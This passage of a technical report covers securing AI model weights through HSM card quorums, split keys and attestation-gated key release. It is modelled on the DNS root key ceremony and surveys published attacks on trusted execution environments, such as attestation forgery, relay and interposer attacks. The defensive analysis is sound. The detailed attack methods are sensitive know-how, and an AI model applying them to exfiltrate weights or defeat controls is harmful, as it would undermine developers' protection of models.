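The crypto officers come from the wider internet community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that holds the next key down the chain. PTI stores each officer's card in a numbered tamper-evident bag inside a deposit box in its safe, and the officer keeps the metal key to the box. The boxes, the bags and the people in the room protect the cards. The PIN adds no secrecy, because PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a public document, sets it to 11223344 for every card.

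At the ceremony, the officers insert three cards into the HSM one at a time. A quorum of officers must then stay while the module is active, which prevents the security gap that leaving a single card in a slot would create. PTI prefers to deactivate the module with cards that were not used to activate it, which also confirms that those cards still work.

A separate group of seven recovery key share holders protects the encrypted backups. Any five of them can rebuild the key that decrypts a backup, but their shares cannot activate a working HSM. They keep their shares in different parts of the world, and each must prove to PTI once a year that they still have theirs. The higher threshold makes sense because the shares are outside PTI's buildings and nobody expects to use them in an ordinary year.

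PTI chose these combinations so that the chance of finding a colluding group is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. With seven officers, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.38%, or one in 266. For each pair of safe controllers, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75%. If there is only one administrator and one witness, each with a 5% chance of being dishonest, the combined chance is about one in 11 million. The card quorum reduces the chance of collusion by a factor of 266, and the people who control the doors and safes reduce it by a further factor of about 42,000.

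The result is sensitive to staffing. With four people eligible for each of the administrator and witness roles, the chance rises to about one in 810,000, just above the target. The result also assumes that people turn dishonest independently of one another. The true chance would be much higher if a government could pressure several of them at once, or if a bribe were large enough to tempt most people.

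### The 2026 ceremonies and the change of key

PTI, which publishes its ceremony records under the name IANA, films its ceremonies and broadcasts them live. The latest was held on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, and produced the signatures for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with a hash to check it against. The agenda set aside four and a half hours, but the times in the file names of the four signing logs are less than 15 minutes apart, so most of the afternoon was spent on the steps around the signing.

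Departures from the script are still common. A crypto officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that one ceremony was the first in two years without an exception to the script. A written record lets people who were not there see these exceptions. PTI keeps its audit data on site for a year and then in an archive for at least ten more. Retention that long would have covered the period for which Microsoft had no logs in the Storm-0558 case.

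On 11 October 2026, a new root key took over. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, counts it as only the second such change since signing began in 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates:

- 26 April 2024: PTI generates the new key, KSK-2024. It replaces a key from 2023 that PTI abandoned before use.
- 11 January 2025: The new public key appears in the root zone, so that computers around the world can learn to trust it.
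- 11 October 2026: KSK-2024 starts signing, and the previous key, KSK-2017, stops.
- 11 January 2027: PTI plans to revoke KSK-2017.
- 22 March 2027: PTI plans to remove it from the root zone.

The ceremony of 12 August 2026 prepared signatures for the quarter in which the key change took place. The logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* include a set for going forward with the new key and others for backing out, so PTI could have reversed the change without reconvening the officers. Staff also destroyed two old HSMs at this ceremony, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* records the destruction of two others in April. Retired modules must be destroyed because they once contained the key.

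### Why weights need a different ceremony

PTI can prepare three months of signatures in an afternoon because signatures are meant to be public and there is nothing to gain by stealing them. A developer can't prepare model loads this way, because a thief could steal an unwrapped weight key left on a server until the next restart. The quorum therefore has to meet at every load, which means 52 times a year for one weekly restart.

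The two cases also differ in what happens after a theft. PTI can publish a replacement key within 48 hours if it suspects that someone has copied the KSK, and its policy describes *undetected* theft as completely unacceptable. Cameras, numbered bags and witnesses are good at revealing theft, which makes it tolerable to keep the HSMs and the activation cards in the same building, even though a burglar who got past every barrier would find both. With a weight key, detecting the theft the next morning would help investigators, but the thief would still have the model even if the key were replaced. Operators should therefore keep the cards for a weight key away from the module and from one another, even though this makes each session slower to arrange.

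If the chain of custody for a backup card or backup HSM breaks during transport, PTI must treat the keys on it as compromised and may not put them into service. A developer could apply the same rule to a new wrapping key if it waits to encrypt any weights with that key until all the cards and backups have arrived.

### Throughput and export of the weight key

An HSM could in principle keep the weight key as well and decrypt the whole file. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so 400 GB takes 25 billion block operations under the weight key. The host can't do any of them on the module's behalf without having the key. At an assumed rate of 100 MB/s, the job takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Rates differ between products, and the time changes in proportion:

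| Decryption rate | One load of 400 GB | 100 servers, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 100 MB/s | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| 1,250 MB/s (a full 10-gigabit link) | 5.3 minutes | 8.9 hours |

A designer should measure a module's decryption rate with large inputs, because its speed at signing short messages doesn't predict that rate well. At 100 MB/s each, 13 modules would have to run in parallel to keep up with one 10-gigabit link. The developer could also decrypt the file once and copy the plain weights to all 100 servers, but then an attacker could steal them from more places.

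The one benefit of slow decryption inside the module is that an intruder on the host can copy only the decrypted weights and never gets the weight key. Sending 400 GB over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost nine hours, which gives the defenders time to notice. This helps only against a thief who already has the encrypted file and would otherwise need to send out only the 32-byte key. A thief who has neither must send out about 400 GB in any case.

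Most developers would therefore let the module unwrap the weight key and pass it to a faster machine, which can decrypt the file in about five minutes. The module can encrypt the exported key so that the receiving machine can read it but the host relaying it can't. The security of the weight key then depends on the receiving machine. The wrapping key stays in the module, where it is better protected than on an ordinary server. This matters most when it encrypts the weight keys of many models.

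A developer can reduce the exposure further by giving each part of the file its own key, as the CryptoTensors format does for each tensor. If the 400 GB file is split into 1 GB pieces, the receiving machine needs each key for 0.8 seconds on a 10-gigabit link and can erase it before requesting the next. An intruder who reads the machine's memory once then gets the key to only 1/400 of the model. An intruder who keeps reading memory throughout the load still collects all 400 keys, and the module has to handle 400 requests instead of one.

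### How card quorums fail in practice

Frequent use weakens a quorum. Three people who must meet every week, sometimes at night, will look for shortcuts, most of which still formally satisfy the three-of-five rule.

| Failure | How it happens | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Cards stored together | One drawer near the module saves time | An inventory finds several cards in one place, or one person can produce three |
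| Shared PINs | Colleagues cover for an absent holder | Records show a card in use while its holder is away |
| Session left open | Nobody wants to return for the next restart | The wrapping key stays loaded for hours, or the module answers requests after the holders have left |
| Compromised host | An intruder takes over the server that talks to the module | The module unwraps more keys than there were model loads |

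Some nShield configurations that follow the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard need a card to authorise most operations, and Entrust's *Configuring Allowed Smart Cards for an nShield HSM* recommends leaving one in the module. If that card belongs to the set that guards the wrapping key, it may also be the card whose removal was supposed to end the session. A developer can avoid this by using a different card set for routine authorisation. Time-outs are a second safeguard, and according to Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)*, they work whether or not a card set is persistent.

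After three honest holders open a session for one model, an intruder on the host can exploit the HSM without breaking it. The intruder can send it every other wrapped weight key in storage, and the HSM will unwrap them all if the same wrapping key covers them. Each request is tiny, so a one-minute session is enough for dozens of models. A separate wrapping key for each model limits the loss to the model that the holders meant to load. The developer can also require signed approval for each unwrapping in addition to the cards, but holders may approve the wrong request if the intruder controls the screen they read it on.

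The best evidence of such misuse is a mismatch between the log of model restarts and the module's log of unwrappings. If one model has a single weight key and restarts once a week, the module should record one unwrapping a week, and a second one needs an explanation. The comparison works only if the module's log is stored where the host can't alter it and someone reads it soon enough to change the weight key before the thief has a copy of the file.

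## Releasing shares only to attested hardware

An enclave can combine the shares on the same processor that decrypts the weight file, which avoids the slow decryption of an HSM. It also keeps the key from the server's administrator, because each holder checks an attestation of the enclave's software before sending its share. This protection depends on the holders checking independently and on the approved software having no way to send the weights out.

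### From challenge to weight key

Suppose each of the five holders runs a share service, a machine that stores one share and answers requests over the network. When a server needs the model, holders 1, 3 and 5 release their shares as follows:

1. The server starts the enclave, and the processor measures (hashes) the combiner program as it loads.
2. The program generates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
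3. Each holder sends the program a challenge, a random number that the holder has never used before.
4. For each holder, the hardware signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the temporary public key and the measurement.
5. The holder checks the signature, its own challenge, and the measurement against its list of approved programs.
6. The holder encrypts its share to the temporary public key and sends it.
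7. The program decrypts the three shares, rebuilds the wrapping key and unwraps the weight key. It then erases everything except the weight key, which it needs for the file.

The host's operating system carries all these messages but can't read the shares, and its swap files and crash dumps contain at most encrypted copies of the enclave's memory. However, many current enclaves are whole virtual machines that run their own operating system inside the protected area. That inner system can still write a key to a log or a crash dump, so the precautions for an ordinary server apply there too.

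### Replay, relay and other attacks

| What the holder does | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|
| Checks that the chip's manufacturer certified the signing key | An emulator poses as an enclave |
| Checks for its own latest challenge | Someone replays an old attestation |
| Compares the measurement with its approved list | An altered program copies the key |
| Checks that debugging is off | The operator reads an approved program's memory with a debugger |
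| Checks the firmware version | Someone exploits a known flaw in old firmware |
| Encrypts the share to the key in the attestation | Someone relays another machine's attestation |
| Looks up the chip in a list of known machines | Someone runs the approved program on hardware they can take apart |

In a replay, an attacker records a genuine attestation and presents it again later. Encrypting the share to the public key in the attestation defeats most replays, since the attacker lacks the private key. But suppose an intruder exploited an unnoticed flaw in March and copied one temporary private key. Without challenges, the intruder could still use the March attestation to collect shares in December. A challenge prevents this because the March attestation can't contain a random number that holder 3 chose in December.

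In a relay attack, the attacker's server poses as the combiner, passes the holder's challenge to a genuine, live enclave elsewhere, and returns that enclave's attestation. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes the result as a compromised endpoint that claims another system's properties. The attestation is correct and fresh, so if the holder sent its share back over the same connection without further encryption, the attacker could read it. The temporary public key prevents this because the attacker can't replace it without invalidating the hardware's signature, and only the genuine enclave can decrypt what the holder encrypts with it.

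The key pair has to be new for every reconstruction. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses designs that attest a long-lived key instead. An attacker who copies such a key once can use attestations of the matching public key from an ordinary computer and read secrets meant for the enclave. A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the genuine enclave will answer it. With shares, the attacker could also decrypt any that were recorded on the network earlier, while the key was in use. TLSLatch, the remedy Gu and colleagues built, attests the one-time key that TLS 1.3 already generates for each connection, without changes to existing applications.

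Some systems have a separate program on the server collect the attestation, so the evidence could come from a different machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses this by having the two programs' enclaves derive a shared key, which they can do only on the same machine. One enclave encrypts the challenge with this key, and the other must decrypt it.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that an attestation normally covers only what the hardware measured at launch. The company treats a whole machine as one enclave and starts programs on it after launch, so different programs on that machine have the same attestation. A holder that checked only the launch measurement would release its share to any of them. Confidential AI therefore also ties each release to a specific program and its startup options. A combiner can avoid the problem by being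 the only program in its enclave.

An attestation doesn't normally reveal who has physical control of the machine. An attacker could buy a suitable server, attach probes to its memory, and run the approved program in a genuine enclave to receive shares. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The share holder compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. This check took about 5 milliseconds on an Intel machine. The organisation can revoke the certificate when it sells a machine, without waiting for the manufacturer. But anyone who controls the organisation's signing key can certify additional machines.

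### Release by a single key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic design a similar release with one key management service (KMS) in place of the holders:

1. The service holds the wrapping key.
2. The enclave opens a secure connection to the service through the host.
3. The enclave sends the wrapped weight key and an attestation that contains a temporary public key.
4. The service verifies the attestation, unwraps the weight key and returns it encrypted to the temporary key.

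This design has one advantage over a split key. The wrapping key stays inside the service, whereas an enclave that combines shares briefly holds the wrapping key at every load. This exposure is another reason to give each model its own wrapping key, unless the developer splits each weight key directly.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the service:

| Location of the service | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
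|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support enclave checks | The provider, or anyone with the developer's administrator account, can change the policy |
| A machine that the developer owns | A cloud administrator can't edit the policy | The developer must build the key storage and the attestation checks, and secure an external connection |
| Inside the enclave that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected hardware | The enclave may have nowhere to keep the key through a restart |

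The cloud provider's service is the most convenient option, but it is also the one in which an intruder with the administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The edited policy no longer requires attestation, so the intruder doesn't have to deceive the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone allowed to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model. Someone assessing such an arrangement should therefore count the accounts that can change the policy or grant others permission to change it. These usually far outnumber the accounts that can currently decrypt.

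A second policy for releasing the key helps only if someone else controls it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a prototype that releases the decryption key for an encrypted model. An Intel service evaluates the hardware's evidence and issues a token, and a key broker compares the token with its policy. The broker then contacts a key management system to get the key, and that system applies its own independent policy. In the sample configuration, however, the broker connects to the key management system at its own machine's address, so an intruder on that machine may reach both. The demonstration also stores the broker's administrator password in plain text files, one of which belongs to the program that requests the key. Bartock and colleagues advise against this on a production system.

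Running the service inside the enclave protects the key best, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require it. A split key can supply the missing storage, with three holders checking the enclave's attestation and restoring the wrapping key at each restart. A service for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets already works somewhat like this. OutLayer's *MPC Vaults* describes an enclave that obtains its master key from a network of threshold key holders at every start instead of keeping it on disk.

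Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline by default for especially risky models, and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. An intruder who finds a way to misuse the service then has to wait until someone connects it. With a three-of-five split, the developer gets the same effect by keeping any three share services offline, since the other two can't release enough shares to rebuild the key.

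### Separate holders and shared weaknesses

With five independent policies, an intruder should need three administrators' accounts instead of one, which is the main benefit of adding separate holders to attestation. Separate holders also limit the damage from a software error in one verifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a key service that validates signatures incorrectly could release the key to a malicious enclave. If only holder 2 has that error, the enclave receives only holder 2's share.

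The gain vanishes if all five holders run the same verifier under one administrator:

| What the attacker has | One key service | Five holders, same verifier and administrator | Five holders, separate verifiers and administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | The key | The key | One share |
| An error in one verifier program | The key | The key | One share |
| An approved program that exports weights | The weights | The weights | The weights |

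If five share services run in one cloud account, the account's owner can edit all five policies alone, which defeats the purpose of a quorum. Shared control can also be less obvious. The five administrators may log in through the same company-wide identity system, or one automated pipeline may install updates on all five machines. All five holders may also accept chip certificates from the same organisation, or tokens from a single attestation service such as Intel's.

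With a threshold of three, no single administrator, verifier program or hosting provider should control more than two of the five holders. This requires at least three of each, with the holders divided two, two and one. Writing three verifiers takes a lot of work because parsing attestations is intricate, so a developer may reasonably settle for separate administrators first. Using three verifiers doesn't protect against a forged attestation, which would pass all of them.

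Automation also puts the shares within reach of network attackers, because a share service, unlike a smartcard in a locked drawer, has to be online whenever a server might restart. Each holder can keep its share in an HSM, but an intruder who takes over the holder's machine can still make the HSM release the share unless the HSM itself checks the attestation.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them, including the approved measurements. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how the builder, who made the model, and the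 custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign the manifest, so neither can write a valid policy alone.

The release follows much the same protocol as an attested share release, including the single-use challenge and the temporary public key. The enclave must then renew its authorisation at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the enclave must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

Renewal gives the developer some control after the release, which a plain share release does not, but it also makes every running server depend on the broker. If 1,000 servers each renew hourly, the broker handles 24,000 renewals a day, and an outage of more than an hour stops the whole fleet. A modified program could ignore a failed renewal, so the mechanism relies on the same measurement check as the release. Wiping the key does not remove the decrypted weights from accelerator memory, so the program has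 to clear them separately.

OPAQUE supplies a software kit and a public suite of 91 conformance checks. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists 32 checks at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The Agentic AI Foundation reports a run in which all 91 passed. In a separate demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key to a program with the approved measurement and refused it to a program with a changed measurement.

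These tests use synthetic evidence, which software generates in place of a chip. They show that the broker's logic gives the right answer for a given input. They leave out several things that a real deployment depends on:

- whether the verifier correctly handles attestations signed under the real certificates of AMD, Intel or NVIDIA
- whether a GPU's signature is valid, since the suite skips this check entirely
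- whether the enclave's memory is really unreadable from outside
- whether a failed renewal really erases the key from memory

The demonstration runs the broker and the model's program in a single Python process, so it doesn't test the encrypted delivery of the key either. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This test is better evidence than the public suite, though it comes from the company that wrote the specification. A developer would still need to repeat it on the machines it plans to use.

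Neither Siddique nor Pogorelec describes any support for split keys. A single broker releases the whole model key, and the joint signatures apply only to the policy. Whoever controls the broker's machine can therefore release the key by ignoring the policy or changing which manifest the broker trusts. The format could probably be adapted so that each of the five holders runs its own broker, trusts the same manifest and releases a share instead of the model key. The approved measurement would be that of a program that combines the shares. The two signatures would then determine the policy, and no single broker could override it.

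### Automated release and human approval

A fleet of 1,000 servers that each restart every 30 days needs about 33 releases a day, or one every 43 minutes around the clock. Each release takes three shares:

| Period | Key releases | Share releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 33 | 100 |
| Day on which every server restarts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Year without extra restarts | 12,167 | 36,500 |

If a person took five minutes to approve each share, the holders would together spend more than eight hours a day on approvals, many of them at night, and would soon stop reading the requests. Human review also adds little here, since machines are better at comparing a 48-byte measurement with a list.

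People should therefore approve policies and let machines release shares. If the developer updates the combiner or the serving software every two weeks, each holder has 26 policies a year to examine, few enough to review each one properly. Changing the approved list should require the holder's own signing key, kept on a smartcard away from the share service. Otherwise an intruder on the share service can approve policies.

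An automated holder can also apply limits that don't depend on the attestation. One extra release is hard to notice among 33 a day, but each server should need a share only about once a month. The holder can therefore refuse a second request from the same chip within a few days until someone explains it. It can also cap releases at, say, 60 a day and require human approval for more. A fleet-wide restart would then need approval in advance. Recovery from a power failure would also need approval, and all 1,000 servers would be requesting shares at once while staff were under pressure to lift the cap.

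Human approval of each release remains practical for a model that few servers load. A research model on four machines that each restart twice a month needs only eight releases a month. Keeping the share services offline by default also makes more sense for such a model. For the fleet of 1,000, even if each release needed only a minute, the services would be online for 33 minutes a day at scattered times, and an intruder would rarely have to wait more than an hour or two for them to come online.

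### Software updates

Any change to the combiner program, even a corrected typo in a log message, produces a different measurement. The holders must approve the new measurement before the updated program can receive shares. They could avoid this work by accepting any program signed by the developer, but then whoever controls the signing key decides for all five holders which programs can receive shares.

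It also doesn't help if the holders all copy the new measurement from the same announcement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. Each holder can then read the changes, build the program independently and compare its measurement with the announced one. This catches an attacker who has inserted code into the developer's build system, because the published program no longer matches its source. The whole process has to be reproducible, including packaging the enclave image. If it isn't, the holders can use binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this is harder to do reliably.

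Removing old enclave versions from the approved list matters as much as adding new ones. If version 8 has a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside the enclave, the attacker can keep a copy and start it long after the developer has moved to version 9. The hardware will correctly attest that it is running version 8, and any holder that still approves that version will send its share. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

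With three of five shares needed, version 9 works as soon as three holders approve it, and version 8 stops working as soon as three holders remove it. In general, a new version needs approval from t of the n holders, and an old one stops working once n − t + 1 holders remove it. Two slow holders therefore can't keep the flawed version working, whereas a single key service with a neglected policy could.

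If the operator installs version 9 only at each server's regular restart, the transition takes 30 days, and the holders have to accept both versions throughout. This is tolerable for an ordinary update, but after a serious flaw is found, the operator should restart the whole fleet within a day or so, which means about 1,000 releases. Removing version 8 from the lists has no effect on a server that already has the weight key, so the operator has to shut that server down or rely on a renewal scheme like the one in the Weight Custody Manifest.

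### Evidence from the GPUs

An attestation of the main processor doesn't cover the accelerators, which are separate devices. If the holders check only the processor, a host administrator might attach a GPU with its debugging features switched on and copy the weights from it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to extend the protection to GPUs and other accelerators. A GPU with its own enclave and attestation can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them itself, so the main processor never sees them. Alternatively, the processor's enclave can decrypt the file and re-encrypt the weights for transfer to the GPU's enclave, in which case both devices need attestation. If the accelerator has no such features, the hardware can at least restrict access to the processor's enclave, but the weights cross the connection to the accelerator unencrypted.

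A holder that asks for GPU evidence has to check that the chip is genuine, that its protected mode is on, and that it is attached to the enclave receiving the share. Without the last check, the attacker can relay evidence from a well-configured GPU in another machine. The common version of the H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 400 GB example needs at least five, and in practice more. The evidence has to cover every GPU and should also cover the links between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of their design's scope.

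The combiner program can instead verify every GPU before it decrypts any weights. The holders approve the rules for this check when they approve the program's measurement. This keeps the share services simpler, but an error in the GPU check then affects every release, however many separate verifiers the holders run.

### Approved software that can export weights

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that an attested application with an approved export function "still has that function". Serving software often has several such functions. It may save a copy of the model after fine-tuning, transfer weights to a neighbouring server to speed up a restart, or send a memory dump to the developer after a crash. The Ollama flaw allowed remote theft partly because the server had a legitimate command for uploading models.

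An enclave that holds model weights should use them only to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host that carries its traffic. A list of permitted network addresses on the host can therefore prevent mistakes, but an intruder can change it, so the restriction has to be part of the measured program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries that the program needs, because an error in any library inside the enclave can give an attacker the same access as a command to export the weights.

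A combiner can be small enough for each holder to read in full, but serving software is usually too large because it includes an operating system and large machine-learning libraries. It therefore makes sense to run the two in separate enclaves. The combiner rebuilds the wrapping key, checks the serving enclave's attestation and sends it only the weight key of one model. A flaw in the serving software can then expose that model, but not the wrapping key.

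Adding holders protects against a dangerous program only if more of them examine it. Even then, if holders 2 and 4 find an export function and reject the program, holders 1, 3 and 5 can still release the key to it. To prevent this, the developer can build each share service to require all five holders' signatures on every new measurement. One holder who finds a problem can then block the program, but a holder who is on holiday can also delay an urgent fix.

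## When attestation is forged

An attacker who can forge an attestation can rebuild the wrapping key without a flaw in the approved software. The attacker runs an ordinary program on an ordinary computer and presents a signed statement that an approved combiner is running there in an enclave. Holders 1, 3 and 5 run their usual checks, find nothing wrong, and encrypt their shares to the attacker's key.

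### Why a higher threshold doesn't help

A threshold forces an attacker to repeat any work specific to one holder, such as taking over an administrator's account. But the attacker only has to steal an attestation signing key once. Each holder sends a different challenge that needs its own signed statement, but signing one takes a fraction of a second.

| Threshold | Administrator accounts to take over | Attestation keys to steal | Statements to sign |
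|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

With the stolen key, the attacker can forge a report that shows an approved measurement, a current firmware version and debugging turned off. The report can still fail one check, the comparison with the holders' list of known machines, because the manufacturer's certificate for the stolen key identifies the chip it came from.

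Researchers have obtained keys from a real service in this way. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program that kept disc keys in Intel SGX, an enclave technology that protects a single program. The researchers took the attestation keys from an outdated PC and ran PowerDVD's enclave code outside any enclave. The service that distributes disc keys accepted the forged attestation and sent them. CyberLink, PowerDVD's publisher, accepted outdated machines because few customers would install firmware updates just to watch a film. An AI developer that maintains its own servers can require up-to-date firmware.

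### Secret Network's shared master secret

Secret Network is a blockchain for private transactions. Its validators, the computers that process transactions, each kept the same master secret in an SGX enclave. In 2022, the sgx.fail researchers bought a PC with a publicly known processor flaw, registered it as a node by following the ordinary instructions, and extracted the master secret from it. They could have used the secret to decrypt every private transaction since the chain began.

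The attestation in this case was genuine. It described a real enclave running the right program, but the hardware no longer kept the enclave's contents secret. The network accepted the machine because Intel's attestation service did not yet reject unpatched processors:

- 5 December 2021: Researchers report the flaw to Intel.
- 9 August 2022: The flaw becomes public.
- 1 October 2022: The sgx.fail researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network and alert the developers.
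- 4 October 2022: Secret Network stops accepting new nodes.
- 29 November 2022: Intel's updated attestation lets the network tell patched machines from unpatched ones. Intel had first planned this for March 2023.

For the 56 days between publication and the freeze, anyone with a suitable PC could register it without expertise, keep the encrypted copy of the secret that the enclave stored on disk, and decrypt it later. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but sgx.fail notes that an attacker could also have prepared a copy without leaving a registration on the blockchain, and nobody can establish whether anyone did.

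A fleet of 1,000 servers that all load the same encrypted weights has a similar weakness, since the weight key is only as safe as the least secure server. The developer can at least have the enclave ask the holders for their shares again at every restart, and never store the key on disk. Then a flaw discovered next year won't open anything that an attacker saved this year.

### Attacks that need physical access

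Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. They affect SGX and the newer technologies Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers the earliest. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) present the other two. The times for the two 2025 attacks come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on enclaves.

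| | WireTap (September 2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDRop (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of its operating system | Control of its software and one brief visit |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes | Minutes to install |
| Technology affected | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
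| Main result | An SGX attestation key | An Intel key that can vouch for any SGX or TDX report | A TDX report with a forged measurement |

Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work had put the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. They took their Intel key from a fully updated machine, so a holder that requires current firmware would still accept the forgery. An attacker who has an attestation key can also forge attestations on another machine, even one with no enclave.

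TEE.fail also undermines the evidence from GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. They didn't need to break the GPU, because a verifier relies on the processor's enclave to identify the attached GPU correctly, and a forged processor report can name any GPU. A holder that requires both kinds of evidence may receive a forged processor report and a genuine GPU report about the wrong machine.

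On AMD processors, the researchers extracted only the signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, not the chip's own attestation key. That still matters for a combiner, which is also a program with a secret in protected memory. Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret Network's master key in much the same way, by reading a private key out of an Intel enclave without forging anything. The WireTap team had already received the master secret of Secret's test network by joining with a forged attestation.

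DDRop's attacker needs physical access to the server only once and does the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest three ways to get that access: a dishonest technician, tampering while the server is in transit, and a legal order. Tampering in transit is a problem for a developer who registers machines on delivery, because the interposer may already be installed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice.

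### The chipmakers' position

Intel and AMD designed these products to resist a malicious operating system, not someone who attaches equipment to the memory. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its view that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

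Chips already in use are unlikely to get a patch, because Intel has indicated that it can't change their memory encryption engine with a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a simpler form of memory encryption, which Intel adopted so that enclaves could grow from 512 MB to 1 TB of memory. This form always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. DDRop exploits a different omission, which is that the processor has no way to check whether the encrypted data it reads is the latest version.

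The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other customers and remote intruders. It is less reassuring to the owner of weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. An attacker who can afford to bribe a technician can also afford the $159 in parts that the attack needs, so guards, cameras and locked racks have to provide the protection that the memory encryption doesn't.

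AMD has occasionally addressed attacks outside its stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns an attack on the security processor, the small processor inside each AMD chip that signs attestations. AMD classified the attack as physical and out of scope but still released firmware fixes.

### Forgery by software alone

Two attacks published in 2026 forge AMD attestations without physical access to the server. They are more serious for a share holder than the interposer attacks because the host administrator, whom attestation is supposed to exclude, can carry them out.

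Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker who controls the host and can replace its firmware can extract the chip's root secret. AMD had designed the signing keys to change with each firmware version, so that an attacker who compromised an old version couldn't sign as a newer one. Each version's key comes from hashing the root secret a certain number of times. Someone with an older key can't reverse the hash to get a newer one, but someone with the root secret can compute every version's key. Requiring a minimum firmware version therefore doesn't protect a holder against a Milan chip whose root secret has leaked, and a cautious developer would leave Milan off the approved list.

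Mior, which became public in November 2026, works on the much newer Zen 5 generation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, as well as a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's security processor signed it. They also used the weakness to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. They tested one processor model and consider the two previous generations potentially affected. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, classes it as a software-only attack.

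Mior falls within AMD's scope because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious BIOS. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December. In the sgx.fail survey of earlier Intel flaws, hardware vendors took almost two months on average to release such updates. If they take as long this time, some servers will remain exposed into early 2027.

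Skyfall, disclosed in the same week, recovered a disk-encryption key from the saved processor registers of a protected test machine without forging anything. A combiner's keys pass through the same registers. The researchers, at ETH Zurich and Google, had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment, but they describe a known technique that an attacker could use instead.

### Registering individual machines

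Checking that the attesting chip is on a list of the developer's own chips is probably the most valuable single safeguard a holder can add, because it makes an attestation key stolen from any other machine useless. Chuang and colleagues also recommend such a list. A fleet of 1,000 two-processor servers needs only 2,000 identifiers.

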